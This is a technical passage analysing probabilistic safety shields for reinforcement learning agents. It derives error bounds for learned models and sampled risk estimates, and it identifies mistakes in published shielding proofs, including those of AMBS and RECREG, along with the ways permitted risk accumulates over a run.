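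R_{k+1}(s) − R̂_{k+1}(s) = Σ_{s′} [P_π(s′ | s) − P̂_π(s′ | s)] · R_k(s′) + Σ_{s′} P̂_π(s′ | s) · [R_k(s′) − R̂_k(s′)]

The first sum is the error made in the next step. Since R_k lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when R_k is 1 wherever P_π exceeds P̂_π and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the difference between one event's probabilities under P_π and P̂_π, which is at most α. The second sum is an average of the differences that remain after that step, so it is at most d_k. The same argument applies with the signs reversed, so d_{k+1} ≤ α + d_k. With no steps left, the two risks are equal, so d_0 = 0 and d_n ≤ nα.

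If the distance is at most α for every state-action pair, the result holds for every policy, because averaging over actions cannot raise the distance above α. It also holds for a check that fixes the first action.

The two-state chain comes close to this limit. With a true failure chance of 0.003 and a learned chance of zero, α is 0.003, so the bound nα is 0.09 for 30 steps, and the actual gap is 0.086. With a learned chance of 0.001, the bound is 0.06 and the gap is 0.057. A slightly sharper bound is 1 − (1 − α)^n, because the two chains can be run side by side so that they separate with probability at most α in each step. With a learned chance of zero, the gap equals this sharper bound.

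Two published proofs by Goodall and Belardinelli give a bound half as large. Their 2023 paper on approximate model-based shielding correctly shows that the distributions over states differ by at most tα after t steps, and *RECREG* shows the same for distributions over paths. Both papers then average the distributions over the n steps and conclude that the risks differ by at most nα/2. For the two-state chain, this bound would be 0.045, about half the actual gap. The averaging is the mistake, because the probability of failing within n steps is the probability of being in the failed state at step n, but the average also includes early steps, by which few paths have had time to fail.

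The error is easy to fix. Both papers allow the model error to take up at most half of a tolerance ε, but they require a distance of at most ε/n per step instead of ε/(2n). The correct bound takes four times as much data, because the number of visits grows with 1/α².

### How many visits this takes

For an event A, meaning any set of possible next states, the visits to a state-action pair are yes-or-no trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the recorded share of A exceeds its true probability by x/2 or more with probability at most e^(−Nx²/2) after N visits. If k next states are possible, there are 2^k − 2 events to consider, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. The L1 distance reaches x only if the recorded share of at least one of these events is too high by x/2 or more, so by the union bound

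P(L1 distance ≥ x) ≤ (2^k − 2) · e^(−Nx²/2)

To make this hold for M pairs at once with error probability δ, each pair gets a share δ/M, and the required number of visits per pair is

N ≥ (2/x²) · ln((2^k − 2) · M / δ)

In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used a tolerance of 0.09 and looked 30 steps ahead. If half of that tolerance, 0.045, is available for model error, the total variation distance per step can be at most 0.045/30 = 0.0015, and the L1 distance at most 0.003. A small grid world with 250 states and four actions has 1,000 state-action pairs. With four possible next states per pair and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3.1 million visits to each pair, or 3.1 billion steps in total. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each Atari agent for 10 million steps, in an environment with far more than 250 states.

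The number of visits required depends mostly on the factor 2/x². Doubling the horizon quadruples this number. The error probability and the number of pairs matter much less because they appear only inside the logarithm.

The bounds in the two shielding papers ask for more. For the same grid world and the same distance of 0.0015, they give the following numbers of visits per pair, depending on whether the designer knows that only four next states are possible or has to allow for all 250:

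| Bound | 4 possible next states | 250 possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 3.1 million | 41 million |
| *RECREG* | 12.6 million | 164 million |
| Approximate model-based shielding (2023) | 97 million | about 490 billion |

*RECREG* uses the same inequality, which Goodall and Belardinelli take from work by Weissman and others. However, they define the L1 distance with the factor ½ already included and then apply the inequality as if it weren't, so they ask for four times the visits necessary. Their result is still valid, only wasteful. (The inequality as printed also has the squared distance in the denominator of the exponent, where it should multiply the number of visits.)

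The 2023 bound applies to a single state, and the table uses the union bound to extend it to all 250 states. The proof of the 2023 bound relies on estimating each next-state probability separately, to within α divided by the number of states, so the required number of visits grows with the square of the number of states. Goodall and Belardinelli call this dependence unwieldy and suggest replacing the total number of states with the number of possible next states when that number is small, as in a grid world.

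All these numbers are worst cases. The formula must hold for probabilities near ½, which are the hardest to estimate, and it assumes that the errors in all 30 steps push the risk in the same direction. If the only unknown is a small failure chance, far fewer visits can be enough. In the two-state chain, 2,694 visits without a failure are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the 30-step risk is below 0.05. There is no equally simple calculation for a model with 1,000 pairs, because the risk then depends on many estimates together instead of one.

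The formula also assumes that N is fixed in advance, so an agent that re-estimates the model as it explores needs the same kind of correction as a shield that may stop sampling early.

### What counts cannot cover

If the agent has never tried an action in a state, the estimate is zero divided by zero. The program has to use a default, such as equal probabilities for all next states, and computes the risk from it. The visit bounds don't help, because they apply only once every state-action pair has enough visits. A shield makes those visits harder to get because it blocks actions that look dangerous. The agent therefore collects little data about these actions, and a wrong estimate that caused one to be blocked may never be corrected.

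A transition that the agent hasn't seen gets probability zero in the learned model, so no simulated path ever takes it. A transition with true probability q goes unseen in N visits with probability (1 − q)^N, which gives the 5% in the running example. Some programs add one to every count so that no estimate is zero. After 1,000 visits without a failure, this gives a failure chance of 1/1,002 and a model risk of about 0.03. That estimate depends on an assumption about the environment, and here it is still only about a third of the true risk. If the designer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, they can rule out an unseen one after enough visits.

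More visits do not help if the model's state omits a variable that affects the risk of failure. Suppose a vehicle has worn brakes during half of the recorded steps, but the state does not include brake condition. The failure chance is 0.0029 per step with worn brakes and 0.0001 with good ones. As visits accumulate, the estimated chance converges to the average, 0.0015, and the 30-step model risk converges to 0.044. A shield with a limit of 0.05 therefore allows the action in both cases, although the 30-step risk with worn brakes is 0.083. The visit bounds do not apply here, because the visits are not independent draws from a single distribution that depends only on the recorded state and action.

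Simulation engineers encounter a similar problem when they fit the wrong type of distribution. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments with a queue, fitting an exponential distribution to service times that had two peaks produced confidence intervals that missed the true value far too often.

The environment can also change. Suppose the agent recorded 100 failures in 100,000 visits, and the failure chance then rises from 0.001 to 0.003. After 10,000 further visits with 30 more failures, the pooled estimate is still 0.0012, which gives a 30-step model risk of 0.035, although the true risk has been 0.086 since the change. Discarding old data would make the estimate follow such changes faster, but would increase its error while the environment stays the same.

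### World models

A world model has no table of counts, and hardly any situation occurs twice in an environment that the agent sees through a camera. The argument that the model is accurate therefore has to come from its training.

Both of Goodall and Belardinelli's methods use a world model called DreamerV3 for high-dimensional environments. It represents the current situation as a latent state, a compressed summary of the images and actions so far. While the agent acts, the network computes a distribution over latent states from the history and the newest image. During a simulation there is no new image, so the network predicts the distribution from the history alone. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these two distributions. The KL divergence of P from P̂ is the average of ln(P/P̂) under P, measured in nats, and is zero only if the distributions are equal.

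In the 2023 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the error in the distribution over the environment's underlying states is at most the error in the distribution over latent states. The proof assumes that the latent state retains all the information in the history about the underlying state. They conclude that training reduces an upper limit on the model error, and they hope that their bounds will then apply.

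Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, require the KL divergence to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which here is at most ε/(2n), so this condition does keep the model error within ε/2. For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.0000045 nats. The divergence between failure chances of 0.003 and 0.001 is about 0.0013 nats, nearly 300 times the limit, yet a developer would probably regard a loss of that size as negligible.

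Even a loss below the limit would not be enough, because the loss is an average over recorded situations and the condition must hold in every state. Suppose that in one recorded situation out of a million, the true chance of a crash in the next step is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.05. The divergence there is 0.83 nats, but it adds less than 0.000001 to the average. In that situation, the shield's estimate is wrong by up to 0.45 after a single step.

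Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their condition is strong and may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the entire state space, but they add that accuracy in the part relevant to safety may be enough. The proof of the simulation lemma supports a version of this. It shows that the model error is at most the sum of the distances at each step, averaged over the paths that the learned model generates from the state being checked. A small average distance can therefore be sufficient, but the average must be over the situations that follow from that state. The training data contain mostly other situations, and the better the shield works, the fewer situations in the data are close to a failure.

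The loss also measures fit to the recorded data. If these contain no crash, a model that predicts crashes never happen fits them perfectly.

In a noisy environment, even a perfect model's loss cannot come close to 0.0000045 nats. If the next image shows the result of a fair coin toss, a perfect model gives each side a probability of one half, while the state computed from the image contains the actual result. The divergence between the two is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. So we can't tell from the size of the loss how much of it is model error. DreamerV3 also uses free bits, which stops penalising the divergence once it falls below one nat, so this part of the training does not push the divergence close to the limit that the guarantee requires.

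A world model whose KL divergence exceeds the limit may still estimate risks well, because the divergence also includes errors in details that don't affect safety, such as the appearance of the background. But the theorem no longer supports the estimate in that case, so confidence in it has to come from comparing predicted with observed failures.

Simple continuous environments are easier to analyse. If the next state follows a normal distribution with a known, equal spread in all directions, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared error of the predicted mean. For this case, and for some linear and other regular systems, Goodall and Belardinelli cite earlier results that give the amount of data needed to meet their condition with high probability.

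The shield in the Atari experiments also depends on other learned components that the transition bound does not cover. One network predicts a cost for each latent state, and the shield uses these costs to decide whether a simulated path is unsafe. If this network misses a collision, the path counts as safe even when the model has predicted every movement correctly. The shield assesses safety over 30 steps but simulates only 15. For the remaining steps, it uses safety critics, which are networks trained to estimate the future cost from the last simulated state. Goodall and Belardinelli introduced the critics because errors accumulate over long simulations, but neither the visit counts nor the nα bound limits the critics' own errors.

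## Adding the two errors in a single check

The sampled risk p̃ differs from the true risk p by the sum of the sampling error and the model error. Since |x + y| is at most |x| + |y| for any numbers x and y, it follows that

|p̃ − p| ≤ |p̃ − p̂| + |p̂ − p|

The right-hand side is a worst case, because the two errors may partly cancel. In the running example with a true failure chance of 0.003 per step, p is 0.0862 and p̂ is 0.0296. If an unlucky batch of 100 paths contains six failures, p̃ is 0.06. The sampling error is +0.0304 and the model error is −0.0566, so the estimate is only 0.0262 too low, although the bound is 0.0870. A shield can't rely on this cancellation, because the signs of the two errors are unknown.

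### The tightened threshold

Suppose that the model error is at most ε_M, and that the shield simulates enough paths to keep the sampling error within ε_S with probability at least 1 − δ. Let ε be the sum of ε_M and ε_S. With the same probability, p is then at most p̃ + ε. To keep p at or below the risk limit Δ, the shield must therefore pass an action only if

p̃ ≤ Δ − ε

With Δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.05. A shield that compared p̃ with 0.10 could allow actions with a true risk of up to 0.15 even when both errors stayed within their tolerances.

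The lower cut-off makes the shield reject some acceptable actions. Since p̃ can be as high as p + ε, only actions with a true risk of at most Δ − 2ε are guaranteed to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, Δ − 2ε is zero, so any action with some risk may be rejected with probability greater than δ. If ε equals Δ, the shield passes an action only if no simulated path fails, and if ε is larger than Δ, it passes nothing.

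The tolerance for sampling determines the number of paths. By Hoeffding's inequality the shield needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε_S²) of them, and with half of ε for each error this becomes

m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

This is four times as many paths as a shield with a perfect model would need for the same ε, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number. For ε = δ = 0.05, the number rises from 738 to 2,952.

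An equal split is simple but not required. The next table shows other splits for ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and n = 30. The model error is at most nα, where α is the total variation distance per step, and the third column gives the largest α that keeps this error within its share. The number of real visits needed to each state-action pair grows with 1/α², and the last column compares this number with the number needed for exact model checking.

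| Share of ε for sampling | Paths per check | Largest α | Visits, relative to exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact checking) | 0 | 0.00167 | 1 |
| One half | 2,952 | 0.00083 | 4 |
| One quarter | 11,805 | 0.00125 | 1.8 |
| One tenth | 73,778 | 0.00150 | 1.2 |

Simulated paths are usually easier to obtain than real steps and harm nobody, which is a good reason to give most of the tolerance to the model. That reason is weaker if the agent has to react quickly, because it collects the real data only once but has to wait while the shield simulates a new batch for every check.

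A shield needs fewer paths if δ only has to cover estimates that are too low, which are the dangerous ones. In that case ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ), and the equal split needs 2,397 paths instead of 2,952.

### AMBS: letting the agent's own policy continue

The 2023 shield by Goodall and Belardinelli, approximate model-based shielding or AMBS, simulates the agent's ordinary policy, which they call the task policy. In their Atari experiments, one check works as follows:

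1. The task policy proposes an action. The shield starts 512 simulated paths from the current latent state, each with this action as its first step.
2. The task policy chooses all later actions inside the world model, until each path is 15 steps long.
3. A network predicts a cost for every state on the path, where 0 stands for a safe state and 10 for a violation. The shield adds these costs up, discounting later ones slightly. For the time after the last simulated state, it adds the lower of two estimates from the safety critics.
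4. A path counts as safe if its total cost is lower than the discounted cost of one violation at step 30, which is about 9.2.
5. The shield passes the action if the share of safe paths is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

The condition in the last step is the tightened threshold, written for the probability of staying safe.

Goodall and Belardinelli give two theorems on how many paths to sample. The first assumes that the shield can simulate the real environment, and applies Hoeffding's inequality with the whole tolerance given to sampling error. The second, for a learned model, requires the total variation distance between the model and the real environment to be at most ε/n in every state, and uses the formula for splitting the tolerance equally between the two errors. Its δ covers only the sampling error. If the model does not meet the accuracy condition,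 the theorem gives no guarantee about the true risk.

When AMBS passes an action, the claim is that the task policy, acting without the shield, would reach an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most Δ. When AMBS rejects an action, it does not check the replacement. In their 2024 paper on continuous environments, Goodall and Belardinelli say the agent stays safe then, provided the backup policy has converged, meaning its training has settled on a good policy. Neither theorem covers this convergence condition.

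### RECREG: one action, then the backup policy

In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli let the backup policy take over after the proposed action, so a low estimate means the agent can probably still be rescued.

For small state spaces with unknown dynamics, the shield estimates transition probabilities from counts. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield computes the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon, or estimates it by sampling. If the result is at most Δ − ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the shield draws a replacement from the backup policy, and the learning rule treats the rejected action as worth zero so that the task policy gradually stops proposing it. The agent then adds the observed transition to the counts.

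Proposition 3 in *RECREG* guarantees that, given an accurate enough model, the shield passes an action only if its true risk is within the limit. This guarantee holds with probability 1 under exact model checking and with probability at least 1 − δ under statistical model checking. But even exact checking may reject an acceptable action, because the cut-off has to allow for model error.

Besides introducing this δ, sampling uses up part of the error tolerance, which a shield that computes p̂ exactly can reserve entirely for model error. Unless the designer lowers the cut-off further, a shield that samples therefore needs a more accurate model as well as many simulated paths.

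Theorem 2 removes the assumption that the model is accurate. If the agent has visited every state-action pair often enough, the model meets the distance condition with probability at least 1 − δ. Given such a model, the sampling error stays within its tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ. By the union bound, which holds even if the two failures are related, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 2δ, or 0.02 when δ = 0.01. Goodall and Belardinelli state 2δ for both exact and statistical checking, but exact checking needs only the model's δ because it has no sampling error.

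The value 2δ bounds the probability that the shield passes an action whose risk is above the limit. It does not bound the share of passed actions that are too risky, which also depends on what the agent proposes. Suppose that the shield passes 5% of the actions that are too risky and half of the acceptable ones. If 900 of 1,000 proposals are too risky, 45 of these pass, along with 50 of the 100 acceptable ones. Nearly half of the passed actions then exceed the limit, although the shield stays within its error probability of 0.05. An agent early in its training may well propose such a mixture.

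Sampling errors also affect what the agent learns, since a wrong rejection sets an action's value to zero and a wrong pass gives a forbidden action some value. For rewards between 0 and R_max and a discount factor γ, Goodall and Belardinelli show that the learned values are within δ·R_max/(1 − γ)² of the ideal ones. No value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only if δ is well below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an error as large as the largest possible value. They point out that δ falls exponentially with the number of paths. Their calculation assumes that wrong rejections are as rare as wrong passes, but the tightened threshold makes wrong rejections common for actions whose risk lies between the cut-off and the limit.

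RECREG also has a version for high-dimensional environments, which simulates the action and the backup policy in a world model. The published algorithm for this version rejects an action only if p̃ is above Δ, omitting the subtraction of ε that the proof relies on. The settings are Δ = ε = 0.01 and 512 paths, so an action passes with up to five failing paths. Subtracting ε would lower the cut-off to zero, and a single failing path would then block the action.

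Goodall and Belardinelli say that the results for small state spaces still hold here if the world model is suitably accurate, but accuracy alone is not enough with these settings. Even with a perfect model, the shield passes an action with a risk of 0.015, one and a half times the limit, about 22% of the time. Their theorem requires about 120,000 paths for a tolerance of 0.01 and a total error probability of 0.01. A shield that passed only batches without failures would be easier to defend, because after 512 safe paths the 95% upper bound on the model risk is 0.0058, which leaves 0.0042 of the limit for model error.

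### Testing the published constants

Because of the mistaken bound of nα/2, both the AMBS paper and *RECREG* accept a distance of ε/n per step. At that distance, the model error can reach ε instead of ε/2. Sampling can add another ε/2, for a total of 1.5ε, but the cut-off allows for only ε.

The two-state chain shows whether this affects decisions. The figures in the following example come from applying the published conditions to the chain and calculating the binomial probabilities. The example itself is not in either paper.

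Let the risk limit be 0.10, the tolerance 0.05, the horizon 30 and the error probability 0.05. The published conditions require 2,952 paths and a distance of at most 0.05/30 = 0.00167. Suppose the learned failure chance is 0.00188 per step and the true one is 0.00355. The difference is 0.00167, so the model meets the condition. The model risk over 30 steps is 0.055. The true risk is 0.101, which is slightly above the limit, so the shield should reject the action.

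The shield passes the action if p̃ is at most 0.05, which means that at most 147 paths in the batch fail. A batch contains 162 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. About 11% of batches contain 147 or fewer, so the shield passes the action more than twice as often as the 5% the theorems allow.

Smaller limits make the problem worse. With a limit of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.005, the conditions require 295,111 paths, and an action with a true risk just above the limit can still pass the check 39% of the time. This pass rate cannot rise much above one half, because a model error of at most ε keeps the action's model risk at or above the cut-off.

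Exact model checking does not have this problem. It would compute 0.055 in the first example, compare it with 0.05 and reject the action every time. The published distance of ε/n is correct for exact checking because there is no sampling error, so the model's error can take up the whole tolerance.

For statistical checking, the simplest correction is to require a distance of at most ε/(2n), or 0.00083 in the first example. An action with a true risk of 0.101 then has a model risk of at least 0.076, and fewer than one batch in ten million would contain 147 or fewer failures. The designer can instead keep the published distance and lower the cut-off to Δ − 1.5ε, which is 0.025 here. The first correction requires four times as many visits, and the second causes more unnecessary interventions. The 2024 paper needs neither, because its condition on the Kullback-Leibler divergence already keeps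 the distance within ε/(2n).

This mistake probably matters little in practice. It changes the required accuracy by a factor of two, and nobody has shown that a world model for an Atari game meets either version of the condition. It matters more for small state spaces, where a designer could collect the required number of visits and then trust the stated error probability.

### The Atari settings of AMBS

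In the Atari experiments, AMBS used a risk limit of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.09 and 512 paths. If the world model were perfect, Hoeffding's inequality would give an error probability of

2 · e^(−2 · 512 · 0.09²) ≈ 0.0005

If half of the tolerance goes to the model, the sampling error has to stay within 0.045, and the same 512 paths give

2 · e^(−2 · 512 · 0.045²) ≈ 0.25

An error probability of one in four is a poor basis for a safety claim. Goodall and Belardinelli list δ = 0.01 for these settings and refer to a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Counting only overestimates halves this probability to about 0.13, which is still far above 0.01. To reach 0.01 with their second theorem, the shield would need 1,309 paths, or 1,138 if only overestimates count.

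The cut-off is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, and 1% of 512 is 5.12, so an action passes with at most five failing paths. With five failures, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on the model risk is about 0.020. If the model error stays within 0.045, the claim can fail only if the model risk is above 0.055. At a risk of 0.055, a batch contains about 28 failures on average, and the probability of five or fewer is about 6 in 100 million.

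The 0.25 figure is therefore mostly a result of using Hoeffding's inequality, which must also hold for risks near one half. Sampling error does not seriously threaten the claim with these settings, and the listed value of 0.01 is safe even though the cited type of bound does not produce it.

The shield is stricter about sampling than it needs to be. With the same 0.045 for model error and an error probability of 0.01, it could pass actions with up to 16 failing paths. For an action with a model risk of 0.02, this would raise the chance of passing from about 6% to 97% without simulating more paths.

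The strict cut-off leaves more room for model error. If the model risk is at most 0.020, the true risk can exceed 0.1 only if the model underestimates it by more than 0.08. But spread over 30 steps, this is an average distance of only 0.0027 per step. In the two-state chain, a model with a failure chance of 0.0003 per step would give a risk of 0.009, while a true chance of 0.0036 would put the risk above 0.1.

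The 512 paths cannot reveal such an error. There is also reason to expect errors where they do the most harm, because the task policy learns entirely from paths simulated in the same world model that the shield later uses to check its actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous shortcut is safe and rewarding, training pushes the policy towards that shortcut, and the shield then allows it. Real experience can correct the model, but only after the agent has taken the shortcut and something has gone wrong.

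The safety critics add another problem, even if they and the model are perfect. The theorem assumes that the shield can determine whether each path fails within 30 steps, but for the last 15 steps, AMBS has only a critic's prediction of the average cost over many possible futures. Suppose that after 15 safe steps, every path reaches a point where the agent crashes on the next step with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays safe permanently. A perfect critic gives this point an expected cost of 8, which is below the threshold of about 9.2. All 512 paths then count as safe and p̃ is zero, although the 30-step risk is 0.8.

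The method works better when the last simulated state practically decides the outcome. If a car is already too fast to stop, the expected cost is close to 10 and the path counts as failing. A later check may still catch an uncertain danger in time, once it lies within the 15 simulated steps. But for such dangers the shield looks only about 15 steps ahead, so a pass does not support a claim about 30 steps. The shield could instead draw a random outcome for each path, using a failure probability that a separate network predicts for the remaining steps. This would remove the bias, but the estimate would then depend directly on that network's accuracy.

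## From single checks to a claim about a whole run

The guarantee for a single check covers one action at one moment. Over the thousands of actions an agent takes in a run, the risks that the shield permits add up, and so do the probabilities that its estimates are off by more than their tolerance.

### Permitted risks add up

Suppose the risk limit is 0.1, every estimate is perfect, and the backup policy never fails. The agent keeps proposing an action that fails immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise does no harm. The risk of taking this action and then switching to the backup policy is exactly 0.1, so the shield allows the action every time. The probability that the agent has failed is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65 after ten such actions and about 0.90 after 22.

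A shield that simulates the agent's own policy would detect this danger, because its estimate includes the agent's later actions. But the estimate covers only the next n steps. In the two-state chain, a failure chance of 0.0035 per step gives a 30-step risk just under 0.1, which passes the check, but a risk of 0.97 over 1,000 steps.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can play safe or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The total risk is 0.19 with one risky action and 0.271 with two. If the limit is 0.2, a shield that uses only the current state allows the risky action in the first step, because the total risk is 0.19 if the agent plays safe afterwards. In the second step, the risk from there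 onwards is again 0.19, so the shield allows the risky action again and the total risk rises to 0.271. To prevent this, the shield would need a record of what the agent did in the first step.

The shield that Brorholt and colleagues use ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. In their "gravity" environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in at any step. The limit on risk was 0.05 per check. With a look-ahead of six steps, the final policies had an average probability of 47.1% of ending an episode unsafely. This fell to 4.0% with a look-ahead of 100 steps and 1.5% with 200. The steep fall suggests that the short look-ahead was the main cause of the 47.1%. Errors in the learned model and the rule that permits the safest available actions when none meets the limit may also have contributed.

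### Dividing one limit among the steps

Theorem 1 in *RECREG* handles accumulated risk by giving each step its own limit. Let r be the highest acceptable risk over the whole run and Δ_t the limit at step t, counting from t = 0. (Goodall and Belardinelli write ε and ε_t.) The theorem assumes that the limits Δ_t sum to at most r and that the backup policy, acting alone from any starting state, fails with probability below r. Under these assumptions, the shielded agent fails with probability at most r, however long the run lasts and whatever the task policy proposes.

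We can assign each failure to the last task-policy action that the shield passed before it. When the shield passed that action at step t, the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy was below Δ_t. The agent follows the backup policy until the shield passes another action, so the failures assigned to step t have a total probability of at most Δ_t. The probability of a failure during the whole run is therefore at most the sum of Δ_t over all steps.

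This argument leaves out failures that happen before the shield passes its first proposal. The published proof counts the backup policy's risk only for runs in which the shield rejects every proposal, but a run can begin with rejections and continue with passes. For an example that is not in the paper, let r be 0.1 and the run have 100 steps, each with a limit of 0.001. From the starting position, the backup policy fails at once with probability 0.09 and never fails afterwards. The shield rejects the first proposal as too risky, so the backup policy acts. If the agent survives, the task policy proposes 99 actions that each fail with a probability just under 0.001, and the shield passes them all. The total risk is about 0.176, although both conditions of the theorem hold.

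The bound is therefore close to 2r in the worst case. To fix this, the designer subtracts the backup policy's risk at the start from r and divides only the remainder among the steps.

For a run of T steps, the designer can set every limit to r/T. For a run without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

Δ_t = 6r / ((t + 1)²π²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so these limits add up to r. The next table compares the two choices for r = 0.1. Its last column gives the number of simulated paths, all without a failure, needed to show that the model risk is within the scheduled limit, with an error probability of 0.00001. This number leaves no room within the limit for model error.

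| Step | Equal shares, 1,000 steps | *RECREG* schedule | Failure-free paths for the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.061 | 184 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00061 | about 19,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0000061 | about 1.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000000061 | about 190 million |

The schedule is stricter than equal shares from the 25th step on. Equal shares require about 115,000 failure-free paths at every step. A shield can simulate that many in a small model if the agent doesn't have to react quickly, but the schedule soon becomes impractical for any shield that relies on simulation.

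Learning an accurate enough model is even harder, because the tolerance for model error has to stay below the step limit. In the 250-state grid world from the discussion of visit counts, a tolerance of 0.045 required about 3.1 million visits to each state-action pair. If the step limit is 0.0001 and half of it is available for model error, the tolerance falls to 0.00005, and the same formula requires about 2.5 trillion visits to each pair.

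Goodall and Belardinelli's shields for video games, AMBS and the world-model version of RECREG, each use a single limit for every check rather than dividing a limit in this way. *RECREG* says that treating the step limit as a free setting gives up the formal guarantee of Theorem 1.

### Budgets that depend on what has happened

Equal shares leave most of the permitted risk unused when most actions are nearly harmless. A shield could instead keep a risk budget and subtract each action's actual risk from it. Goodall and Belardinelli warn against subtracting the full risk of the action and everything after it, because the later risk would be counted again at the next step. They subtract only the chance of immediate failure, then adjust the remainder to account for the agent's survival. If the budget is b and the immediate risk is q, the new budget is (b − q)/(1 − q).

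This rule is less wasteful, but it can still let the total exceed the limit. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads with equal probability to a dangerous state or a safe one. The backup policy fails with probability 0.18 from the dangerous state and never from the safe one. The risk is 0.09, so the action passes. No failure can happen immediately, so the budget is still 0.1 in both states. In the dangerous state, the shield rejects every proposal and the backup policy fails 18% of the time. In the safe state, the agent can take another action with a risk of 0.1. The total is 0.5 · 0.18 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.14.

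The budget has to differ between the two states. If the dangerous state gets 0.18 and the safe one 0.02, the average is still 0.1, and so is the total risk. *ProSh* (2025), a shielding method that pairs every state with a remaining budget, similarly requires the average budget after a step to approximately equal the budget before it. It also requires that some policy can approximately keep to the budget in every state. However, its budgets limit an expected discounted cost, in which later failures count for less, so they do not directly limit the probability of failing during a run.

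Even exact knowledge of past risk is not enough for a shield to judge whether a policy stays within a limit for the whole run, because the shield observes only the path the agent takes. In another example from Heck and colleagues, a fair coin toss decides which of two states the agent enters, and in each state the agent can choose between certain safety and certain failure. If the limit for the whole run is 0.5, a policy may choose failure in one of the two states but not in both. A shield that observes the agent choosing failure in the first state cannot determine what the agent would have done in the second. Permitting that choice in both states allows a total risk of 1, while forbidding it in either state blocks a policy that was within the limit.

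From this, Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave unchanged every policy that is already within it. They instead decide before the run which risky choices the shield will permit. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, add risky choices one at a time, and keep each addition only if the worst behaviour the shield then permits is still within the limit.

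Heck and colleagues prove that a shield extended during a run can permit unsafe policies even if every version of it is safe. In the coin example, each version permits failure in only one state, but a shield that adds permissions during the run permits failure in whichever state the agent has entered, so the agent fails in every run. Heck and colleagues therefore update their shield only between episodes.

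### Error probabilities add up too

All of this happens even if the shield's risk values are exact. Estimating them from simulated paths adds a second sum, this time of the checks' error probabilities. If each of 1,000 checks has an error probability of 0.01, the union bound on the probability of at least one miss is 1,000 · 0.01 = 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The looseness of the bound is only part of the problem. If each check actually missed with probability 0.01, independently of the others, about ten would miss in a typical run, and only about one run in 23,000 would have no misses.

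Setting δ to 0.00001 for each check brings the total back to 0.01. By Hoeffding's formula, the number of paths grows by a factor of

ln(2/0.00001) / ln(2/0.01) ≈ 2.3

With a tolerance of 0.01, a check then needs 61,031 paths instead of 26,492. For a million checks, the error probability of each check has to be 0.00000001, which requires only 3.6 times as many paths as the original 26,492. For a run without a fixed end, the error probabilities can follow the same series as the risk limits, with δ_t = 6δ/((t + 1)²π²). The check at the thousandth step then needs about 3.7 times as many paths as a single check with error probability δ.

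So making misses rare over a long run takes few extra paths. Keeping the total risk small takes far more, because a step limit that is 1,000 times smaller requires about 1,000 times as many failure-free paths, or a million times as many if the designer uses Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to the limit.

The result of one check may influence which action the agent proposes next. The sum is still valid if the shield simulates a new batch for each check and the guarantee for that batch holds regardless of what happened before.

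### Fresh errors and persistent errors

The shield draws new paths for every check, so a dangerous action that passes because of an unlucky sample will probably not pass the next time. An error in the learned model stays until somebody changes the model, so it can let the same dangerous action pass every time.

Take the action from the running example with a true 30-step risk of 0.086, and a limit of 0.05. With 1,000 recorded visits and exact model checking, the shield wrongly passes this action with a probability of about 0.2. Now imagine another shield that has an accurate model but simulates so few paths that each check wrongly passes the action with probability 0.2. The agent proposes the action ten times:

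| | Sampling error, accurate model | Model error, exact checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong passes | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| Probability that all ten pass | 0.0000001 | 0.2 |

The averages are equal, but sampling error spreads the wrong passes over nearly all runs, whereas model error concentrates them in one data set out of five. If the shield passes an action only when two separate batches agree, the probability of a wrong pass falls from 0.2 to 0.04 with the accurate model. This helps little with a wrong model, because the second batch almost always gives the same result as the first.

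A designer needs to count the error probability of a fixed model only once, however long the run. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed data set using an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. They divide the permitted error probability among all transitions, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains the true value. They then calculate each action's risk using the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. Their theorem states the guarantee for one state at a time, but the proof relies on a single event, that all the intervals are correct. If they are, the shield does not underestimate the risk of any action in any state, so δ does not grow with the length of the run.

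This argument covers only the error probability. Galesloot and colleagues apply the same risk limit in every state and disregard past risk, so the risks their method permits still add up over a run.

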